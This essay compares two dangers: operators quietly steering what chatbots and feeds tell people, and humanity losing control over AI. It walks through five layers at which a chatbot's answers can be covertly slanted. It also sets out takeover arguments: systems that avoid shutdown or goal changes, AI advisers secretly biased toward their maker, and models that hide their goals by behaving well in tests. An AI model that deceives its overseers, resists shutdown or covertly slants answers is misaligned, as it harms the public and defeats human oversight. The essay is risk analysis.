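# Control of AI-mediated information as a route to societal breakdown, compared with loss of control over AI

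## Platforms, AI systems and the meaning of breakdown

AI-mediated communication is communication that an AI system selects, ranks, summarises, writes or answers before a person sees it. Examples include a post near the top of a Facebook feed, the paragraph Google shows above its search links, and an email a colleague drafted with ChatGPT. Each of these systems has an operator, which is the company, government or person able to change how it behaves for its users.

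Two worries about AI and society start from this arrangement. One is that a few operators will shape what billions of people read and hear, to the point that elections, courts and the press no longer work. The other is that AI systems themselves might come to act outside anyone's control, including the operators'. Marc Faddoul, director of AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platform algorithms, wrote in a March article in the Taipei Times (2026) that a handful of self-interested gatekeepers are a more pressing threat than AI systems that go rogue. Others consider rogue AI the more pressing threat. The disagreement arises partly because writers use the word "breakdown" for quite different outcomes.

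### Selecting, answering, composing

A feed algorithm is the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order. Other people write the posts, so the operator's influence lies entirely in choosing and ordering them. An article that reaches a large audience in third place would reach almost nobody in three-hundredth place. Its author cannot easily tell where it was placed, and readers cannot see each other's feeds.

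Chatbots and search summaries answer questions directly. A chatbot is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Grok, that writes its own replies. Faddoul describes the change as a move from curator to editor, because Facebook and Google chose which articles to show, whereas a chatbot merges articles into a single authoritative-sounding text. A reader who could have noticed disagreements among ten links must now trust one paragraph or look for other sources.

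Writing assistants compose text that people send under their own names. The newsletter post *When AI Starts Shaping What We Believe* contrasts social media, which influences what people encounter, with AI, which influences what they produce. If an assistant slightly softened every letter of complaint about a ministry, the officials and newspapers receiving the letters would mistake the mild tone for public opinion, and nothing in the letters would identify the assistant's operator.

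Products increasingly combine these functions. Google is merging AI Overviews (the summaries above search results), its conversational AI Mode and ordinary search into one service, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, monitor a user's email and calendar and flag changes without a prompt, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A chatbot company therefore now selects information as well as answering questions. The position paper *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (2025) adds that AI also receives information, besides producing and mediating it. What people write can end up in the next model's training data.

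### Five places to change an answer

A chatbot's reply depends on more than its language model. Faddoul lists five layers at which an operator, or someone with influence over the operator, can alter what users are likely to read. One invented case illustrates all five. A government plans a tax on data centres, and the company behind a popular chatbot would have to pay it.

The bottom layer is the training data, the large body of text from which a model learns language and facts. The company could leave out studies that favour such taxes and include its trade association's reports many times over. The model would then learn mostly one side of the question. This method is slow because it requires a new round of training, and imprecise because nobody can predict very exactly how it will affect a particular answer.

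The next stage is training on feedback. Human reviewers or a second AI system score draft answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that scored well. Faddoul notes that AI "teachers" working from a written set of principles increasingly replace human reviewers. At this stage, the company might tell its reviewers to treat any answer that calls the tax fair as unbalanced and mark it down.

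When a chatbot searches the web, retrieval software fetches documents and passes them to the model, which writes its reply from them. The company could remove two newspapers that support the tax from the software's sources, and the reply would still cite real articles accurately. Faddoul thinks advertising in chatbot replies raises a further concern about objectivity at this stage, as it does in ordinary search.

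A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model along with the user's question. Changing it requires no retraining, so the operator can easily edit it and later reverse the edit. One added line would be enough: "If asked about the data-centre tax, begin with the jobs at risk." Grok's system prompt became public in 2025, and Faddoul quotes its directive not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

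Safety filters, the last layer, check the question before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. They have legitimate uses, such as blocking requests for bomb-making instructions. In the invented case, the company sets the filter to treat questions about campaigning for the tax as prohibited political content, so the user gets a polite refusal.

Some of these interventions are much easier for an outsider to detect than others. A refusal is visible, and a tester who asks the same question in many wordings will find which ones trigger it. A sudden change of system prompt may show up as a sudden change in answers. A slant from the training data causes no refusal or sudden change, and there is no neutral version of the model to compare it with. Operators also have to make choices at every layer to have a working product, so a choice alone says little about their motive.

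A slant can arise even without any decision by the operator. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an analysis by Andrew Friedman for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites research that found a correlation between low media freedom and pro-government bias in models' answers in local languages. About three quarters of the Chinese-language results were more pro-regime than the English baseline. A plausible explanation is that governments that control the press also indirectly shape the text models are trained on.

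### How many people these systems reach

Mediasat reports that OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September 2026 and still at more than 1.2 billion at a press briefing on December 2. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the company's earlier figures, starting with 100 million in November 2023. Google says its Gemini app has one billion users and AI Overviews has 2.5 billion monthly users.

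OpenAI also says that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five of Google's. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained the comparison, and that an outside estimate from mid-2025 data was about 12%. All of these numbers except the 12% estimate come from the companies themselves, and the user counts include people who only want help with code or a recipe.

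The best figures on news use come from an annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers 48 markets, mostly whole countries. On average, 54% of respondents get news from social media and video networks, which lead for the first time, ahead of television at 52% and news organisations' own sites and apps at 51%. This is mainly because television and news sites have lost 13 and 12 percentage points since 2020, while use of the networks has been largely stable. Facebook is the largest platform for news at 43%, followed by YouTube at 34%, Instagram at 26% and TikTok at 20%. The share of people who use only such networks for news has doubled since 2020, to 12%.

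Chatbots are a much smaller channel. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of respondents call AI their main source. Use is higher in the youngest group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). It doubled in South Korea and Greece but did not grow in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. Use for elections also appears low. Friedman cites surveys in which 9% of Americans planned to research the 2026 midterms with a language model and 9% of Britons had used a chatbot for political information, though only 4.5% of Britons used one to help decide their vote.

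So in 2026 a person who wanted to influence the news most people see would still do better with a large feed than with a chatbot. AI systems still matter for two reasons. First, search summaries reach people who never open a chatbot and would not count themselves among the 10%, although Google keeps the summaries off most breaking-news queries. Second, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks especially high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, or with low trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania. An operator who slanted those replies would influence both the news and how people check its reliability.

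Distrust offers some protection, but less among people who use chatbots. Only 20% of all respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of users. Across 27 markets, only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. By their own account, then, a little under half of users regularly look at the source. The click-through figure for search is 19% of respondents, but the gap partly reflects how few people use chatbots for news.

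### Power concentration and loss of control

Power concentration is a shift of important decisions to a small group of people whom others can no longer check. Stead and Hobbs define the extreme form more strictly in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, with three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with a huge market share but no control over its critics would meet the first condition at most.

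Control of information is relevant to the second condition. Stead and Hobbs distinguish political, economic, military and epistemic disempowerment. They use "epistemic" for cases where an actor shapes what populations know and believe through censorship, disinformation, persuasion and the curation of what people see. This can work alongside other forms of power. For example, a government that already controls the police gains more from a compliant chatbot than a company that has only the chatbot.

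Their account of entrenchment explains why AI might make such an order last. Heads of state have always needed generals, officials and intelligence chiefs who could turn on them, and soldiers and workers who could refuse to cooperate. If loyal AI systems do that work, the ruler no longer has to keep those people content. Values built into AI systems could also persist after the ruler dies or the society's views change.

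Loss of control occurs when one or more AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Both conditions must hold, so a chatbot that produces bizarre answers until engineers restore the previous version that afternoon does not qualify. Misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, users or society intend, is not enough by itself, because an operator may notice the difference and retrain the system. An AI system that faithfully serves its owner against everyone else is still under the owner's control, even though the public does not control it. The useful test is whether anyone could still successfully order the system to stop.

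### Capture, fragmentation and collapse

Societal breakdown means that institutions such as elections, courts, the press or markets no longer do what people rely on them to do, and that ordinary remedies (an appeal, a rival newspaper, the next election) cannot repair them. At least three outcomes fit this definition, and the example of an election illustrates how they differ.

Under capture, institutions keep their form but serve whoever controls them. The polls open on time and officials count the ballots, but the election commission answers to the president, and voters have heard little about his opponent that he did not approve. Under fragmentation, people no longer share enough facts to argue, vote or coordinate on a common basis. The count may be honest, but half the country believes it was fraudulent, and there is no court or broadcaster that both halves trust. Under collapse, institutions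 stop functioning. Officials abandon the count, or they finish it and nobody enforces the result.

A captured state can be stable and go on collecting taxes, paying pensions and running trains. Whoever controls it has good reason to keep it working, since they gain more from a working state than a ruined one. Its courts have broken down for a citizen who needs a fair trial, but this differs from the breakdown of a country that has no functioning courts or police. An argument that a few operators could bend elections to their interests therefore supports the possibility of capture, but a further argument is needed to show that capture would lead to collapse.

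Fragmentation does not require a controller. In one respect it is the opposite of capture, because a ruler who wants obedience usually wants people to hear the same thing. But a single operator could also cause fragmentation by giving every user a different account of events. Fragmentation may then lead to either of the other outcomes, because people who cannot agree on the facts may fail to act together in an emergency or against someone who is taking over the courts.

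The table compares the two classes of scenario in their plain forms.

| | Control of information | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An operator, or a government able to direct one | One or more AI systems, beyond what any operator can direct |
| By what means | Ranking posts, shaping answers, steering drafts | Whatever access the systems have, such as code, accounts, money or persuasion |
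| What fails first | Independent reporting and open criticism, then the elections and courts that depend on them | The operator's ability to monitor, correct or shut down the systems |
| Could people notice? | With difficulty, since users rarely see one another's feeds and answers; insiders and outside testers have a better chance | The operator might notice first, unless the systems conceal what they do; the public may learn only from the damage |
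| Could they reverse it? | Yes, while courts, elections and rival channels still work; hardly, once control is entrenched | Yes, while shutdown still works; afterwards only at very great cost, if at all |

Some cases are hard to place on either side of the division. Stead and Hobbs mention AI systems that someone has given specific loyalties. If an employee secretly makes a company's model loyal to himself, the company has lost control of it but the employee has not, so the case is one of power concentration. Conversely, an operator might misunderstand an AI system's aims, let the system rank a feed, and believe that the operator was still in charge until it tried to change the ranking.

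## The case that control of information is the more serious danger

In a June 2026 commentary for Asia Times, Derek Levine, who writes on technology and US-China relations, argues that the most serious risk is "the concentration of informational power in a small number of companies and states", together with the fragmentation of shared reality as AI systems tailor their answers to each user. Some people wanted at least the option of pausing work on the most capable AI systems because they feared that AI might begin to improve itself and outpace human oversight, but Levine thinks they are worrying about the wrong thing. He describes the risk from informational power and fragmentation as slower than a takeover but more immediate.

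Faddoul ranks the dangers in the same order. In his Taipei Times article he argues that democracies, unlike authoritarian states, depend on having many sources of information and being able to see how those sources work. An operator that can quietly adjust a chatbot's answers does not need overt censorship, and Faddoul writes that leaving such power unaccountable is to "invite techno-authoritarian drift".

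The writer Nafeez Ahmed goes further in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*. He focuses on what he calls collective information architectures, the means by which humanity makes sense of the world and acts in it. He argues that ecological, energy and economic crises are already destabilising politics, and that a society that used AI to reinforce its most destructive ideologies now could end in "breakdown, a new dark age, or even collapse". His follow-up, *AI and the Global Phase-Shift*, describes AI as the fifth great information disruption since the first human settlements, one that could also lead to something better.

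Levine and Ahmed both rank control of information as the greater danger partly because they discount the risk of losing control over AI, and this is the weaker part of their arguments. Levine says that AI finds patterns but lacks the lived experience behind inventions such as the smartphone. But a system would hardly need an inventor's imagination to copy itself to an unmonitored server. Ahmed wrote when GPT-4 was new that chatbot technology was already peaking and that OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and has since moved on to a sixth generation. The case is stronger if it rests on what control of information can do, whatever AI's limits turn out to be.

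### The argument step by step

Two other works supply parts of the argument that these commentaries leave out. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces how the AI already in search engines and social networks could make catastrophes more likely. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how people might fail to notice that they are losing power. The full argument has five steps, though none of these writers sets it out in quite this form.

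1. A few operators control the main channels through which people learn about events. Size alone is not enough for this. People must also lack an easy way round those operators, such as a newspaper they trust or a neighbour who was there. In 2026 the condition comes closer to holding for feeds than for chatbots, which hardly anyone yet calls a main source of news.

2. Control of the channels changes what people believe, or keeps facts from them. To change beliefs, an operator needs a persuadable audience, and Faddoul cites a study in *Nature* in which chatbots swayed moderate and undecided voters. Hiding a fact takes no persuasive skill. Chinese chatbots do it by censoring references to the Tiananmen Square massacre. But the fact has to be missing from every channel a curious person is likely to try.

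3. People lose the common knowledge they need to act together. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Suppose ten thousand people each privately think an election was stolen. If each believes the others are content, they will all stay at home. The step therefore requires that people cannot learn one another's views in some other way, for example at work or from a broadcaster that everyone watches. Convincing fakes make this harder. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the "liar's dividend", which is the chance for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

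4. Elections, courts, the press and protest stop checking those in power. This holds only if these institutions depend on the affected channels. A judge who hears witnesses under cross-examination has a source of information that no feed ranks. A judge who relies on an AI summary of ten thousand pages of filings is more exposed.

5. The damage outlasts the chance to repair it. Whoever benefits must be able to block the usual remedies, such as a new law or a competitor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that in 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The two sides then reached an agreement, so the platforms had leverage but could not simply ignore the state.

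A chain like this is less probable than any of its links. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 33% (0.8^5). A person can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. But serious harm does not require the whole chain. A country that lost its common knowledge would suffer from fragmentation even if none of the later steps followed.

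### Epistemic interference

Almost nobody wants a handful of people to make all the important decisions, not even most of those who are powerful today. Hadshar argues that everyone else might still fail to stop it because of epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and to coordinate in their own interests.

80,000 Hours lists four possible causes. Companies and governments have reasons to keep advanced AI work secret, and outsiders cannot oppose work they don't know about. Events may move so fast that only people with the best AI systems can follow them. AI advisers may favour the companies that built them. Finally, people with superior AI could run more intense persuasion campaigns than any before. For example, they could approach each member of Congress with a separate strategy, including money and AI help for the next campaign.

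In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar placed such causes on a spectrum. At one end, nobody intends harm, but tools that help people make sense of the news may arrive late because companies have stronger reasons to build AI for research or the military. Unequal access is somewhere in the middle, because an organisation with the best models and the most data may understand events far better than the public without having deceived anyone. Propaganda, deliberate distraction and biased models are at the other end.

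She is most worried about interference combined with wealth and with seizures of power. A group that takes over a government or a leading company also gains its information channels. Rich people can already pay for research and publicity, but they have to find competent staff and wait for the results. With AI, they could buy analysis and get it almost at once. Confused citizens are slower to resist both the influence of the rich and a seizure of power. Information can even determine whether a coup succeeds, because soldiers who think the plotters have already won may not fight them.

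A brief note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power*, makes a similar point about democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press and other checks by those in office. The note argues that some routes to backsliding require a majority in a referendum or the legislature, which people who correctly understood their interests would usually refuse to provide. It concedes that a sufficiently powerful executive could go ahead anyway and present them with a fait accompli.

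Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that anyone would trust ChatGPT on the subject of OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people could also have dismissed everything on the internet, but instead they developed habits about which parts to believe. She thought people might abandon AI systems that were outrageously biased, but a milder bias worried her more because it would be hard to organise a boycott over it. She also pointed out that the public is only one check on power. How journalists and supreme courts get their information in ten or twenty years may matter more.

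Hadshar's account only partly supports the ranking. 80,000 Hours judges that epistemic interference on its own "probably won't" produce extreme power concentration. She also told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration, only about moderate concentration of a kind familiar from history.

### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours uses a story about an invented American company, Apex AI, to illustrate how these forces could combine. In 2029 Apex's AI matches human scientists at AI research, and the systems then improve one another very quickly. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into Project Fortress. A secret Oversight Council of officials and executives runs the project. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies much of its equipment. The table separates what automated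 labour contributes to the story from what control of information contributes.

| Year | Automation of labour | Control of information |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Automated research gives Apex an early lead over its competitors | Apex provides the council's data analysis and AI advisers |
| 2032 | AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, unemployment rises, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers | The council's economic models oppose any block on Apex's merger with its rival Paradox, and people's AI advisers defend the merger |
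| 2035 | The US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated | Systems from Apex and Paradox draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other council members see; the news reassures the public |

The turning point is the merger, which would give one company 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The president proposes to block it, but the council's models, which run on Apex technology, predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory if he does. He quietly drops the proposal, though nobody has threatened him or taken away his authority. The software behind the forecast is secretly biased toward one of the merging companies, and less advanced models cannot detect the bias.

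One can test how much each factor matters by removing it. If labour is still automated but the advisers are honest, the president learns what the merger would do and may well stop it. But the country's revenue still comes from a few companies, and its unemployed citizens can no longer threaten to strike, so power might concentrate anyway, more openly and perhaps more slowly.

Suppose the advisers are biased but the economy still runs on human work. Apex might get its merger and become a very large company with a biased product, but the government would still need taxpayers, and anyone planning a coup would still need soldiers. Other companies would probably have models good enough to detect the bias, because Apex would lack the automated research that gave it its lead.

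In the story, the executives use control of information to win particular decisions and stop opposition from forming. Automation makes those decisions very valuable and deprives the public of the means to reverse them. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council but see no need to, because thousands of small nudges already give them what they want. The scenario is fiction, so it can show how control of information and automation might work together, but it isn't evidence that they will.

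### Owners who steer and designs that steer

Faddoul gives real examples that may resemble the case of the Apex executives, who know what they want. In October 2025 Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia meant to provide training data for Grok and offer an "anti-woke" alternative to Wikipedia. Earlier that year Grok had started amplifying unsubstantiated claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk's company blamed unauthorised modifications, but Faddoul remarks that such bugs all seem to match Musk's own views. The pattern is suspicious, though it does not establish who made the changes or on whose instructions. Faddoul also reports that after Donald Trump's second inauguration Apple changed its AI training instructions to avoid calling the president's MAGA supporters "radical" or "extreme". If Apple did this to please the new administration, it shows that an operator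 can serve a government without being ordered to.

In the unintended version, nobody chooses a political result. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, search engines and social networks earn more from advertising when people stay longer, so their engineers design ranking systems to maximise measures such as time spent. Angry and emotional posts do well on those measures. Users then see more of what they already respond to, which hardens their views, and misinformation spreads more easily in a polarised public. The system may also learn to change what people want, because predictable users are easier to serve.

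In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) fear that chatbots will repeat this history. They write that about half of Americans use AI daily, mostly through free products from a few large companies that have every incentive to behave as the social platforms did. Personal assistants add a new reason to stay with one provider, because someone who has spent two years telling an assistant about her family, health and work will not want to start again with a competitor. Sanders and Schneier therefore propose that regulators let people take this personal context with them when they switch. They also point to public alternatives such as Switzerland's Apertus model, which does not depend on profit.

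The two versions call for different remedies. If an owner is steering, a court order, a change of ownership or an embarrassing leak may be enough to stop it. If the steering comes from a commercial design, it would continue under an honest owner who needed the same revenue. The likely damage also differs. An owner with a political aim can push a country towards capture, while a design that rewards whatever holds each person's attention tends towards fragmentation. In that case the harm may build up without anyone directing it, which is close to what some writers call accumulative risk.

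In practice the versions can merge. During its 2016 information campaigns, Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed algorithm to create large groups of like-minded people, and then gradually made them more receptive to disinformation. Facebook had not built its feed for that purpose. Similarly, 80,000 Hours notes that an AI adviser might favour its maker because the company trained it to, or because nobody considered how the training might skew it. A user could not tell which had happened.

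### One account or many

Levine worries that a few companies will control what people learn. He also expects AI to place each person in a separate "information world", because two people can ask the same question and get different answers, whereas traditional media at least sent everyone the same message. These two worries seem to conflict, since one would expect control by a few companies to give everyone the same official story.

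The two are compatible because an operator can lead people to the same conclusion by telling them different things. The invented company from the previous section, which wants to defeat a tax on data centres, could use its chatbot to persuade a pensioner that the tax will raise electricity bills, an engineer that it will lead to job losses, and an environmentalist that it will drive data centres to countries with dirtier power stations. All three would then oppose the tax, even though they had read different texts and might disagree about nearly everything else.

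An operator could also give everyone the same answer on a few subjects and personalise the rest. This is roughly what happens in the Apex story, where the news and people's AI advisers all suggest that there is nothing much to worry about. Or the operator could set potential opponents against one another so that they never agree on a common complaint. Personalisation helps in each case by hiding the method, because few people will see the answers their neighbours receive, whereas anyone can buy two rival newspapers and compare them.

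So one operator could produce both concentration and fragmentation, but the combination would not suit every purpose. A divided public suits a government that only wants to be left alone, but people who have lost their common knowledge will be hard to mobilise for a war, rationing or a rally, because the government has to tell them something in common. The operator also runs a practical risk, since the more versions it gives out, the more chances journalists and testers have to find two that contradict each other.

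The tension does affect Levine's remedies. His main proposal is real competition among AI systems, so that no single group of companies dominates. That would make it harder for anyone to impose one conclusion, but it would do little to preserve a shared reality, and could weaken it further if companies competed by telling customers what they wanted to hear. His call for transparency and for training in schools and workplaces addresses this problem more directly, because people who know that answers vary have a reason to compare them.

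### Why its supporters rank this danger first

One reason is that control of information doesn't require superintelligence. The paths to catastrophe that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, involve recommender systems, advertising and surveillance tools that were already in use. This argument is strong for fragmentation but weaker for lasting rule by a small group, which in Hadshar's account depends on AI that can replace most human work. However, she thinks interference matters more if AI advances gradually, because turning control of information into power takes time, and a sudden leap might not leave enough time.

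Supporters also say that the process has already begun. Besides Grok and Apple, Faddoul mentions the €120 million fine that the European Commission imposed on X in December 2025 for breaching transparency obligations, which exist partly so that outsiders can check what a platform does. But the fine also shows a public institution still restraining an operator. And although a danger that has already begun is easier to document than one that has not, that does not by itself make it larger.

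According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, known for her work on surveillance capitalism, have repeatedly argued that the story of an imminent takeover by superintelligence distracts the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that companies are accumulating now. They may be right that it diverts attention, but a warning can be correct even if it is convenient for an industry, so their argument does little to show how likely a takeover is.

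Hadshar gives a different reason for paying the subject more attention, which is that few people work on it. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration. She says that with so few, the problem could be a hundredth as important as human extinction and still be a competitive choice for someone deciding what to work on. Her claim is about where one more person would be useful, and 80,000 Hours still puts AI takeover at the top of its list of problems.

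The most distinctive reason is that bad information weakens the response to every other danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the term "existential risk factor" for something that may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself but makes such a disaster more likely or harder to deal with. In a pandemic, quarantine and vaccination work only if enough people trust the authorities that ask for them, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the conspiracy theories that spread during COVID-19. The public and politicians must agree that climate change is a danger before they will act on it. Polarised voters also tend to elect representatives who will not compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws on either problem. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a country that could not agree on whether an AI system had escaped would be slow to act against it.

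Even so, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge that AI's effect on relations between states, rather than its effect on information, deserves particular attention, because tension between states bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They call the comparison highly uncertain. Under their argument, the importance of information also depends partly on the size of the dangers people cannot deal with without it. If loss of control over AI is one of the largest of these dangers, that is a strong reason to protect the channels through which people would learn of it, but it does not make control of those channels the greater danger.

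## The case that loss of control over AI is the more serious danger

People who rank loss of control first usually accept that companies and governments can misuse feeds and chatbots. They are more worried that a highly capable AI system with the wrong goal could take power from everyone, including the operator who built it, and that humanity might get no second chance. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome is the death of every human being. Many who share his ranking think extinction is unlikely but still consider the risk too high to accept.

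### Intelligence, goals and power

The argument starts from two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. For example, if a programmer reverses a chess program's scores for winning and losing, the program will choose moves that lead to a loss, and a more powerful search will make it better at losing.

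According to the orthogonality thesis, a sufficiently intelligent machine might understand human values perfectly well and still act on something else, as a con artist understands what his victims want. This is a reply to the common reassurance that such a machine would realise that killing people is wrong and refrain from it. But the thesis only concerns what is possible, and does not show that training will produce a dangerous goal.

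Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to raise a pension fund's returns would benefit from more money and computing power, and it could not trade while switched off. A supervisor who planned to give it a different goal would be an obstacle. The system would have these reasons even if it had no hatred of people or survival instinct.

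A small calculation shows why instrumental convergence applies to so many goals. Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal assigns values to the ten outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so in nine cases out of ten the system does better by avoiding shutdown. However, developers do not pick goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. The danger from instrumental convergence therefore depends on how reliably training produces the goals developers intend.

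### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned these ideas into a step-by-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion among these tasks. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

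| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% |
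| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these figures give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first two premises are mainly about technology and money. A system that can run a project is worth more to a customer than one that only answers questions, and companies already sell agents that compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts.

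The third premise is much more disputed. Carlsmith claims that unsafe systems may be easier to build than safe ones and look just as good, not that safe ones are impossible. Developers judge a system largely by its behaviour in tests, and a system with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to miss.

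The fourth premise adds that the problem shows up after deployment, in situations the tests did not cover. The fifth is harder to establish, because people would try to stop it. After a trillion dollars of damage, governments would presumably shut systems down and impose much stricter controls, and other AI systems could help them. Power-seeking would have to grow faster than that response could contain it. The last premise is close to a value judgement, since someone might think a future run by AI systems could still be good.

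The overall figure is very sensitive to the two premises that Carlsmith puts at 40%. Someone who accepted his other estimates but gave each of these premises 80% would arrive at about 21%, while giving each 10% would lead to about 0.3%. Carlsmith also places less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in capabilities or a single dominant actor, so evidence that AI is advancing gradually does not refute his argument.

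### Conditions for losing control, and disagreement about them

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is.

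Capability is only one condition for losing control of an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes it from propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses its abilities to undermine control. A system also needs an opportunity, such as access to the internet or to the computers on which it runs. A model that can copy itself but never tries to, and that runs on a closed network, meets only the first of these three conditions. But people can provide the opportunity themselves, and the *Singapore Consensus* notes that control could also be lost if someone deliberately released a highly autonomous system.

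The best measure of the disagreement comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its surveys ask how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. In the 2023 survey, answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). In the next, from December 2024, the median was 10% and the middle half of answers fell between 1% and 25% (Hanania, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*). That range still rules out treating the danger as negligible on expert authority, so Hanania goes a little too far when he concludes that a non-expert can learn little from a field so divided.

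Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in an earlier AI Impacts survey, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the question does not specify a mechanism. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar answers in 2023. This shows that the result does not depend on one wording, but it does not show that the respondents' guesses are accurate.

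### Why a small chance might outweigh a larger one

Extinction is irreversible and worse than any other outcome compared here. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 1% chance that everyone dies means 83 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The loss is far larger if future generations count as well. On this reasoning, loss of control could be the more serious danger even if capture of a country's institutions were many times more likely.

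Loss of control need not end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes from which people could not recover, including dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity. The comparison with an entrenched human ruler is much closer for these outcomes, because both could last indefinitely.

Supporters of the ranking also argue that an AI system could be a harder opponent than a human ruler. Human rulers have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so people could bargain with them. People have also voted rulers out or waited for them to die. An AI system that no longer depended on human work would have little reason to bargain, and it could keep copies of itself running for centuries. Stead and Hobbs point out that loyal AI systems could free a human ruler from some of the same limits. But the ruler would still need breathable air and food, and would probably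 want other people around, while an AI system might need none of these things.

The speed of AI progress matters because people correct most mistakes after noticing them. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. If such systems did a year's research in a month, they would do 24 years' research in the time it took to pass a law that needed two years.

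In a 2026 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether earlier, smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time.

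In September 2026, several people in the industry said the danger was close. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

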